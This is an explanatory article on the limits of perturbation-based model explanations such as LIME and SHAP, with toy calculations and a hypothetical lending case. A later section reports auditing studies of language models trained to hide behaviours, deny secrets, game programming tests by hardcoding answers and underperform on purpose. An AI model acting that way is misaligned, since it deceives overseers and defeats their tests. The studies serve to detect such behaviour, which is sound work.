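# The limits of explaining a black-box model by perturbing its inputs

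## How does a perturbation-based explanation work?

A perturbation-based explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction, which a separate program assembles by altering the model's input and recording how the output changes. The best-known programs of this kind are LIME, which dates from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. People use them on models too large to read, such as a neural network with millions of parameters or a forest of a thousand decision trees. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and predicts flu. The program strikes "sneeze" from the record and runs the model again, and the predicted probability falls; it strikes "no fatigue" and the probability rises. After many such trials the doctor gets a short list, with sneezing and headache counting towards flu and the lack of fatigue counting against it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used a flu example of this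 sort to introduce LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*

The program needs only black-box access to the model, which means submitting inputs and reading outputs without seeing the parameters or the computation in between. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, such as deleting a word or swapping a value. The explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after training without changing the model. The alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short decision tree or a sum of a few weighted terms. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify most explanation techniques as post hoc and note that such explanations may not reflect how the model produced its output.

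LIME is a local method, which explains one prediction, whereas a global method describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The permutation test, for instance, is a global method that shuffles one column of a table of data, so that each row receives another row's value, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become overall. Local and global answers can differ. Income might be the most important column in a lending model and still make no difference to an applicant whom the model would refuse at any income. Ribeiro and colleagues were aware of this, and to give a view of the whole model they picked a small, varied set of predictions and explained each one.

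### Why people wanted a method for any model

The reasons for treating the model as a black box were mostly practical. Many of the most accurate classifiers of 2016 had no readable form, and Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that a method that assumes nothing about the model will also work on future classifiers. A practitioner choosing between several models can explain them all in the same terms.

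"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone reading the explanation could see that the classifier relied on irrelevant words, which they couldn't have learned from its accuracy.

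Most earlier techniques for explaining image models needed access to gradients, intermediate activations or weights, and some worked only on particular network designs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a method that needs no such access, so nobody has to rewrite it when the network changes.

### The common recipe

The methods share four steps: choosing the features used to describe the input, removing or changing some of them, querying the model with the altered input, and, after enough queries, summarizing the recorded changes in the model's output in a form a person can understand.

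An explanation can use different features from those the model receives. An image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel, and a text classifier may receive long vectors of numbers that represent words. An explanation in terms of these numbers would be hard to read, so LIME describes an image by its superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a text by which words it contains. These human-readable parts are called simplified features.

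*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that three choices specify each of 26 published methods: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to track, and how to summarise the results.

Most models accept only complete inputs, so removing a feature usually means replacing it with something else, called the baseline. The baseline may be a fixed value, such as zero or a grey patch, or a distribution. With a distribution, the method draws many replacement values and averages the model's outputs. Some of the 26 methods blur part of an image, others fill it in with a generative model, and a few train a new model for every set of features. Under the strict definition that Covert and colleagues adopt, some of these methods do not remove the feature completely. For example, a mountain is still recognizable after it has been blurred. LIME has a similar problem with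 tabular data, because it replaces a categorical value with one drawn only from the other values, so the result still depends on the value it removed.

A perturbation-based explanation usually tracks the model's prediction. It can instead track the prediction's error against the true label, and averaging that error over a whole dataset turns a local explanation into a global one. The results have to be summarised because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, more than a million for twenty features. Most methods return an attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Others return only the set of features that matter most.

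A model small enough to check by hand shows what these choices do. It has three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and it computes

$$f(z_1, z_2, z_3) = 0.1 + 0.3\,z_1 + 0.4\,z_2 z_3 .$$

The feature $z_1$ adds 0.3 whenever it is present. The features $z_2$ and $z_3$ add 0.4 only when both are present. The input to explain is (1,1,1), where the output is 0.8. The baseline for every feature is 0, so removing all three leaves an output of 0.1, and the explanation must account for the difference of 0.7.

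The simplest summary measures how much the output drops when each feature is removed on its own. Removing $z_1$ lowers the output to 0.5, a drop of 0.3. Removing either $z_2$ or $z_3$ lowers it to 0.4, a drop of 0.4. Each score is correct for its own feature, but the three add up to 1.1 rather than 0.7 because they count the joint effect twice. Adding single features to the empty input instead gives scores of 0.3, 0 and 0, which miss the joint effect.

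### LIME, step by step

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) summarizes the original model with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it near one input. Here, the surrogate is a weighted sum.

LIME first represents the input $x$ as a string of binary digits $x'$, with one digit for each simplified feature, all set to 1. A review with forty distinct words becomes a string of forty 1s. To create each sample $z'$, LIME randomly chooses how many 1s to keep and which, then sets the rest to 0. It turns $z'$ back into a real input $z$ by deleting the words or greying out the superpixels whose digits are 0, then runs the model on $z$ and records the output $f(z)$. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of a thousand trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

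The aim is a local description, so a sample that keeps most of the input should count for more than one that has lost nearly all of it. LIME gives each sample the weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the sample and the original (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images) and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off. A sample at distance $\sigma$ counts for 0.37 of a sample at distance zero, and one at twice that distance for only about 0.02.

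What remains is to fit the surrogate $g(z') = w \cdot z'$. LIME looks for the weights $w$ that make the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, under one restriction: at most $K$ of the weights may differ from zero. $K$ is the number of words or patches that the user can cope with. Finding the best $K$ features outright would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the survivors by least squares. Those $K$ weights are the explanation. (Ribeiro and colleagues admitted that some behaviours escape such features and such sums.)

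The toy model has only eight possible inputs, so there is no need to sample. If all eight have equal weight and the surrogate includes an intercept, the best fit is $0 + 0.3\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.2\,z_3$. It accounts for about 81% of the variation in the model's outputs ($R^2 \approx 0.81$). But it is off by 0.1 on all eight inputs, including the one being explained, (1,1,1), where it gives 0.7.

In practice, LIME would weight the eight inputs unequally. If $D^2$ is the number of features removed, a kernel width of 1 raises the weights on $z_2$ and $z_3$ from 0.2 to about 0.29. As the width shrinks towards zero, these weights approach 0.4, the value given by removing one feature at a time. The weight on $z_1$ stays at 0.3 because $z_1$ does not interact with the other features.

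### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the credit by a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for games in which several players win something jointly. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their real values, and $F$ for the set of all features. Then

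$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the toy model, adding $z_1$ always raises the output by 0.3, so $z_1$ scores 0.3. Adding $z_2$ raises it by 0.4 if $z_3$ is already present and by nothing otherwise. Since $z_3$ comes before $z_2$ in half of the six orderings, $z_2$ scores 0.2, and by symmetry so does $z_3$. The scores sum to 0.7, the gap between the baseline output and the prediction.

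Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called this exact adding-up "local accuracy". They considered explanations that are sums over binary features, as LIME's are, and proved that only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

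Lundberg and Lee took this as a strong reason for every method in the class to use Shapley values. But the theorem settles only how to divide the credit once every subset $S$ has a value $v(S)$, for a given way of turning simplified inputs into real ones. It doesn't determine how to choose $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over the conditional distribution of the missing features, given the values of the features in $S$. That distribution is difficult to estimate, so KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for black-box access, draws the missing values from the data without regard to the features still present, as if the two groups were independent.

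KernelSHAP is LIME with a different kernel. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted regression returns the Shapley values if it drops the limit on complexity and gives a sample with $|z'|$ of its $M$ features present the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)} .$$

This weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must agree with the model on both. Among the other sets, the weight is greatest for those that contain almost none or almost all of the features. With ten features, a set of one or of nine gets a weight of 0.1 and a set of five gets 0.0014. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to the nearly complete sets. Lundberg and Lee described LIME's settings as heuristic and showed that LIME loses local accuracy or consistency as a result. Fitting all the scores at once also reduces the number of queries needed. In their trials on two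 decision trees, KernelSHAP came closer to the true Shapley values than older sampling methods did with the same number of model evaluations.

For three features the six intermediate sets all get the weight 1/3, and KernelSHAP's surrogate for the toy model is $0.1 + 0.3\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.2\,z_3$. Its three weights are those of the equal-weight fit. Its intercept is not, and the errors fall in different places:

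| Input $(z_1,z_2,z_3)$ | Model | Equal-weight fit | KernelSHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| (0,1,0) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (0,0,1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (1,1,0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (1,0,1) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (0,1,1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The KernelSHAP surrogate is exact at the prediction and at the baseline, but in exchange it has an error of 0.2 wherever only one of $z_2$ and $z_3$ is present. A reader given only the three scores cannot tell which of the two surrogates produced them.

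### Occlusion, RISE and Anchors

Occlusion is older and simpler than LIME. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". This is the same one-at-a-time removal that gave 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 on the toy model.

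RISE hides many parts of the picture at once. Petsiuk and colleagues generated random 7-by-7 grids of zeros and ones, enlarged them smoothly to the size of the image, and used 4,000 of these masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The importance of a pixel is the model's average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible. One of the resulting maps showed that a network had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep because it misclassified the black sheep as a cow. On the toy model, averaging over all eight inputs, RISE gives $z_1$ a score of 0.5 and each of the others 0.45, so it ranks $z_1$ first, whereas occlusion ranked it last.

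*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. It searches for conditions that are locally sufficient for the prediction, meaning that while they hold, the model almost always returns the same class, whatever the values of the other features. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that receive the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025) formalises the search as maximising coverage among rules whose precision meets a set threshold with high probability. The requirement is probabilistic because sampling can only estimate precision. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code for text instead looks for the shortest rule, since short rules tend to cover more inputs.

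If a cut-off at 0.45 turns the toy model into a yes-or-no classifier, the anchor for (1,1,1) is the rule "$z_2$ and $z_3$ are both present". The rule has 100% precision, covers two of the eight inputs, and leaves out $z_1$, the feature with the largest Shapley value. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people given linear explanations or none.

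### Fidelity and plausibility

The toy model's scores are all calculated correctly. How accurately they represent the model is a question of fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) defines fidelity as how well the explainer mimics the black box's decisions, which anyone can measure by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the model's. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses a more demanding definition, in which faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The $R^2$ of 0.81 measures mimicry and is no evidence that the surrogate reaches its outputs in the same way as the model. In fact, the surrogate works differently, because it adds $z_2$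 and $z_3$ while the model multiplies them.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then writes a sentence justifying each of another model's predictions. Its sentences will sound right even though nothing ties them to what the other model did. They argue that where an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

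The two properties can conflict even in a simple test. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a network that recognises cars by the road beneath them. A common way to grade an image explanation is to check whether it falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. An explanation that correctly points to the road would fail this test.

Lundberg and Lee described to volunteers a sickness score that was 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither, and asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. SHAP's attributions matched their answers much more closely than LIME's did. Because the volunteers knew how the model worked, the study tested more than whether an explanation looks convincing. But it measured whether Shapley's division matches common intuitions about fair credit on a model with two inputs, so it doesn't show that SHAP correctly explains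 a network no volunteer understands.

Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts. Ribeiro and colleagues had already assumed this when they introduced LIME in 2016. They conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they required only local fidelity, a match with the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the input. The toy model's complete description is one line of arithmetic, and even there three scores do not capture the product in it. Nobody can read the complete description of a large network, which is why it needs an explanation.

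## What can inputs and outputs not show about a model's insides?

The toy model multiplies $z_2$ by $z_3$. Another program might take the smaller of the two instead:

$$0.1 + 0.3\,z_1 + 0.4\,\min(z_2, z_3) .$$

Since each digit is 0 or 1, the minimum always equals the product, so the two programs give the same output on all eight possible inputs. A third program could do no arithmetic and look up the answer in a table with eight rows. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and RISE give all three programs the same scores. Even someone who has queried all eight inputs can't tell which program produced the answers.

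The same holds for any method with black-box access and any two models that agree on every input. The method has to choose its first query before it has seen any output, so it sends both models the same one, and they return the same answer. Its second query can depend only on that answer, so it is the same again, and so on to the last. The method ends up with two identical records and draws the same explanation from each. If it samples at random, as LIME does, the explanations may differ slightly, but only as much as two runs on a single model would. (Someone who timed the answers might tell a lookup table from a long calculation, but timing is information beyond the outputs.)

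In practice nobody can query every input of a large model, so an investigator can't tell apart models that agree only on the inputs tried. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't in general guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. But more queries would not help distinguish the three programs above.

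### Two lenders

Two hypothetical lenders score applicants on income and postcode alone. Both start from 0.3, add 0.2 for a high income, add some points for the postcode, and approve anyone who scores at least 0.6. The first lender's model looks up the share of the postcode's residents who belong to an ethnic minority, treats that share as the probability that the applicant does too, and awards 0.4 × (1 − share) points. The second lender's model stores a number of points for each postcode and contains nothing about ethnicity.

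| Postcode | Minority share | First model's points | Second model's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An applicant from postcode D with a high income scores 0.54 with both lenders, and both refuse. The baseline is an applicant from postcode A with a low income, who would score 0.66. Changing D to A raises the first applicant's score by 0.32, and changing the high income to a low one reduces it by 0.20. Because the score is a plain sum, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all give the same explanation of the refusal for both lenders: −0.32 for the postcode and +0.20 for income.

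The explanation is accurate for both models, and it correctly attributes the rejection to the postcode. It omits ethnicity because ethnicity is not an input. To measure what the inferred ethnicity contributes, someone would have to change it while keeping the postcode at D, and no change to the input can do that.

An auditor with census figures could learn more without opening either model by plotting scores against each postcode's share of minority residents. The scores fall in a straight line as that share rises. This is evidence of a disparity, but it is the same for both lenders.

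The law partly determines whether the difference between the lenders matters. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, say this duty was meant partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves. They point out that an unfaithful notice would let a lender cite an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. "Postcode" might be such an innocuous reason for the first lender.

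A 2026 federal rule makes the distinction more pressing. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it removed the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but kept the ban on disparate treatment. An effects test looks at how a lending practice affects a protected group, and these two lenders affect the group in the same way. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of the protected characteristic itself, and outputs alone can't establish whether a lender did that.

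### Identical explanations as a requirement

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require an attribution method to give the same attributions to any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They call such networks functionally equivalent and the requirement implementation invariance. They argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that does not refer to how the network is built.

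There was also a practical reason to require the same attributions for networks that compute the same function. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training can arrive at either of two equivalent settings, depending on where it started. If the attributions differed between the two, people would be reading meaning into a difference that came only from the starting point.

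Some methods with full access to the network fail this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks as an example:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$

where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. When $x_1$ is at least 1 the two inner expressions are equal, and when it is less than 1 both networks output 0, so $p$ and $q$ always agree. At the input (3, 1) both output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both output 0.

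DeepLIFT is an attribution method that works backwards through the layers. At each unit it multiplies by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In $p$ the last unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one half, and the attributions are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. In $q$ the last unit's ratio is 1, and the attributions are 2 and −1. Shapley values, which depend only on outputs, are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

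LIME meets the requirement, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider one of its strengths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as meeting it too. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses the same standard to criticise a method that finds interactions between features by reading a network's first layer. Two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, so the method may describe unimportant details of a network's structure instead of its decisions.

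*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits on the grounds that they work on any system, whatever its inner workings, and that their results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. This guarantee holds for the queries the auditor made, but not for a summary of them, such as a list of Shapley values. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

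How much this view concedes depends on whether the details of a model's structure matter. An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision needs only the model's behaviour, as does an engineer checking whether a text classifier relies on the word "Posting". But a court asking whether a lender used ethnicity needs more than that. Sundararajan and colleagues said they aimed to understand input-output behaviour, and conceded that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

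### Behaviour and mechanism

A claim about behaviour describes what a model outputs for which inputs, while a claim about mechanism describes the steps it takes to get from input to output. "Moving from D to A would raise this score by 0.32" is a claim about behaviour, and it is true of both lenders. "The model estimates the applicant's ethnicity and lowers the score accordingly" is a claim about mechanism, and it is true only of the first. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as an accurate reflection of the model's true reasoning process, which requires a claim about mechanism.

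Experiments on inputs establish what causes a model's output to change. It is easy to change one input to a model and hold the others fixed, which is hard to do in medicine or economics. If the score rises from 0.54 to 0.86 when the postcode changes and the income doesn't, the change of postcode caused the rise. If the model has no randomness, a single pair of queries is enough to prove this. The result applies only to the model, and does not show that living in D makes anyone less likely to repay a loan.

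A summary of many such experiments is less reliable than a single one. The toy model's $z_2$ has a Shapley value of 0.2, yet removing $z_2$ lowers the output by either 0.4 or 0. Casper and colleagues doubt that black-box explanations reliably identify causal relationships between a system's inputs and outputs. That doubt is fair for the summaries, but it doesn't apply to the individual comparisons they are computed from.

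The usual tests of faithfulness don't reveal the mechanism either. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of them in a common form, and all eight grade an explanation using the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones. The explanation "postcode" would therefore get the same grade for either lender's refusal.

Mechanism may matter even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because the two lenders' models agree only as long as nobody alters them. Suppose a new census puts the minority share in postcode D at 0.6, and both lenders update any census data in their models. The first model then gives D 0.16 points instead of 0.04, which raises the applicant's score to 0.66, enough for approval. The second model has no census data to update, so it still rejects the applicant, and nobody could have predicted this difference from queries made before the update.

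### What access to the internals adds

Auditors of commercial AI systems have mostly been limited to black-box access, in which they choose inputs and observe outputs. Casper and colleagues contrast this with white-box access, which lets auditors inspect a model's weights, activations and gradients and train it further. They also describe a third kind, outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

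Casper and colleagues' case against relying on queries alone isn't only about explanations. An auditor who can only query a system can't study its input and output filters separately from the model. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper is a survey and an argument, not an experiment, and the access it recommends meets commercial resistance. It quotes Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, as saying that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They also describe ways to protect trade secrets, such as an interface that runs an auditor's analysis on the developer's servers without letting anyone copy the parameters.

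The gradient of a model's output with respect to its inputs measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient, so it cannot show how they differ inside. The advantage of having the gradient is speed. Casper and colleagues point out that some black-box attacks use many queries to estimate gradients that white-box access would supply directly and more precisely. Integrated gradients, the attribution method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation and does not show how the network is organised inside.

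Activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce for a given input, depend on the implementation. In the first lender's model, the intermediate values for this applicant would include 0.90, the minority share. In a neural network, such a quantity may be spread over many units, and researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. By questioning the chatbot, the auditor can only collect examples of it pandering or not pandering. If a probe couldn't tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way. A probe that succeeds is weaker evidence that the chatbot will pander, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

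To find out whether the network uses the inferred ethnicity, an investigator has to change the internal units directly. Keeping the postcode at D and overwriting the first model's value for inferred ethnicity, 0.90, with 0.10 raises the score from 0.54 to 0.86. This experiment, which can't be done by changing the input, shows that the inferred ethnicity accounts for the whole loss of 0.32, rather than some other property of the postcode.

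*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as modelling a neural network's internal causal structure, so that a behaviour appears as a series of computational steps applied to the input. Many researchers look for circuits, parts of the network that together carry out a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that circuits are not the only way to model a mechanism. In the 1990s, for example, researchers sorted the internal states of networks that read one word at a time into a few categories and described each network as a machine that moves between those categories.

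A well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". Some components detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this among the field's successes but warns of a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining reasoning or deception in the largest current models.

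### Investigators with and without access

Results so far are mixed on whether internal access helps in practice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. A second language model, the investigator, could chat with the target, usually with the help of one extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

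The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box. In each, another model wrote many varied prompts, and the target had to continue a piece of plain text (58.0% success), write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), or finish a reply whose opening words the tool had supplied (51.6%). Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, these tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

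The investigator caused some of the failures. One model had learned to pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. An internal tool found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Internal tools did help in other cases. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an internal tool, though with one of the black-box tools it was found in 15 of 16.

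Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a model resembling the first lender's. They trained a language model to answer first-person questions as though the user were a particular gender, but to say it had no information about the user's gender if asked. A smaller model then had to guess the gender. When they supplied the opening words of the trained model's reply, so that it had to complete a sentence disclosing its secret, the smaller model guessed correctly over 90% of the time. Tools for examining the trained model's internals also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its activations hold little trace of it.

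That study also shows that a test can easily overstate how well internal tools work. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models only on examples related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and the internal tools did unrealistically well on one of the two models until the researchers added ordinary conversations to the training data.

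Other experiments have favoured deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. They also cite *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a concealed objective.

None of these studies tested LIME or SHAP, which remove parts of one input and score those parts. The studies' black-box tools allow a much wider range of queries, because an investigator can ask the model any question and have it continue any text. The results also don't contradict the equivalence argument, which concerns models that no query can tell apart, like those of the two lenders. Each hidden behaviour in *AuditBench* appears in the model's outputs for some inputs, and the secret gender shapes the model's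 advice. An investigator with only black-box access could in principle discover all of this, and the experiments measured how quickly a given tool helped them do so.

### Several explanations for one network

Even with internal access, one network can support many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not.

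The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to run every possible part of it on its own, and they found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing the step in the algorithm and the matching units in the network, then checking whether both outputs changed in the same way. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

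As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

These results come from tiny networks on tiny tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should have to show why. They also consider the possibility that the problem doesn't matter, because an explanation that lets people predict and control the network may be good enough even if another works equally well. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions.

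Part of the difficulty comes from the test for circuits, which checks only whether a part of the network gives the right outputs when run alone. This repeats the black-box problem on a smaller scale. Researchers can rule out some candidate explanations with a stricter test, such as one that requires an explanation to account for the units it leaves out. With black-box access, however, no stricter test can distinguish two models whose outputs are always the same.

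Even the two lenders' models are harder to tell apart from the inside than the table suggests. The second model's points are always 0.4 × (1 − share), so a probe trained to recover the minority share from its stored points would succeed perfectly. An investigator could also treat the 0.04 for postcode D as a disguised estimate of ethnicity, change it to 0.36, and see the score rise exactly as that interpretation predicts. The models differ because the first computes its points from a census table, which the second doesn't have. If the second lender's staff had once used the census to work out the stored points, only the lender's records would show it.

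## What do simplified features and simple surrogates leave out?

The two lenders' models gave identical outputs, so no query could tell them apart. Perturbation methods also lose information that queries could have supplied, first when they describe the input in simplified features and again when they condense the outputs into a weighted sum or a list of scores. A more flexible surrogate can reduce the second loss, but it can't recover what the features leave out.

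Ribeiro and colleagues thought the right way to describe an input depends on the reader. A machine-learning practitioner might understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while a layperson may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

### Words, patches and bins

LIME describes a text by the words it contains, which leaves out their order. Suppose a classifier that scores headlines for novelty gives 1 to "Man bites dog" and 0 to everything else, including "Dog bites man". Deleting any word from "Man bites dog" lowers its score to 0, so each word gets a Shapley value of one third. Someone who saw those values would expect "Dog bites man" to get the same score. LIME deletes words but never rearranges them, so it doesn't test the effect of their order.

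The simplified features also leave out repetition. Each distinct word has one digit, so if a review contains "not bad" in one sentence and "not good" in another, LIME deletes both copies of "not" together and gives them a single score.

For images, the description depends on where a program draws the borders between patches. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed "any standard algorithm" for this, and different algorithms draw different borders. Let the toy model's three features be three regions of a photograph. If the algorithm merges two regions into one patch, LIME and SHAP can only remove them together, and the Shapley values change:

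| Patches | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 separate | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 1 separate, 2 and 3 merged | 0.3, 0.4 |
| 1 and 2 merged, 3 separate | 0.5, 0.2 |

Region 1 ranks first when all the regions are separate and last when regions 2 and 3 are merged. With 2 and 3 merged, a weighted sum fits the model with an $R^2$ of 1, but it doesn't show that region 2 adds nothing without region 3. When 1 and 2 are merged, region 3 scores less than half as much as the patch containing region 2, although regions 2 and 3 play identical roles in the model.

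Tabular data has a similar problem. Kumar et al. (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that, under one method of filling in missing values, counting an exact copy of a column as a separate feature changes the other columns' scores.

Sorting numbers into bins hides differences within each bin. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000, and an explanation describes a refused applicant's income of 28,000 as "between 25,000 and 40,000". An applicant who earns 35,000 fits the same description but gets the loan, and the explanation doesn't show that the refused applicant was 2,000 short. The bin can also distort the queries, because the method has to turn it back into an actual income to run the model. If the method picks incomes evenly across the bin, the lender approves two thirds of them.

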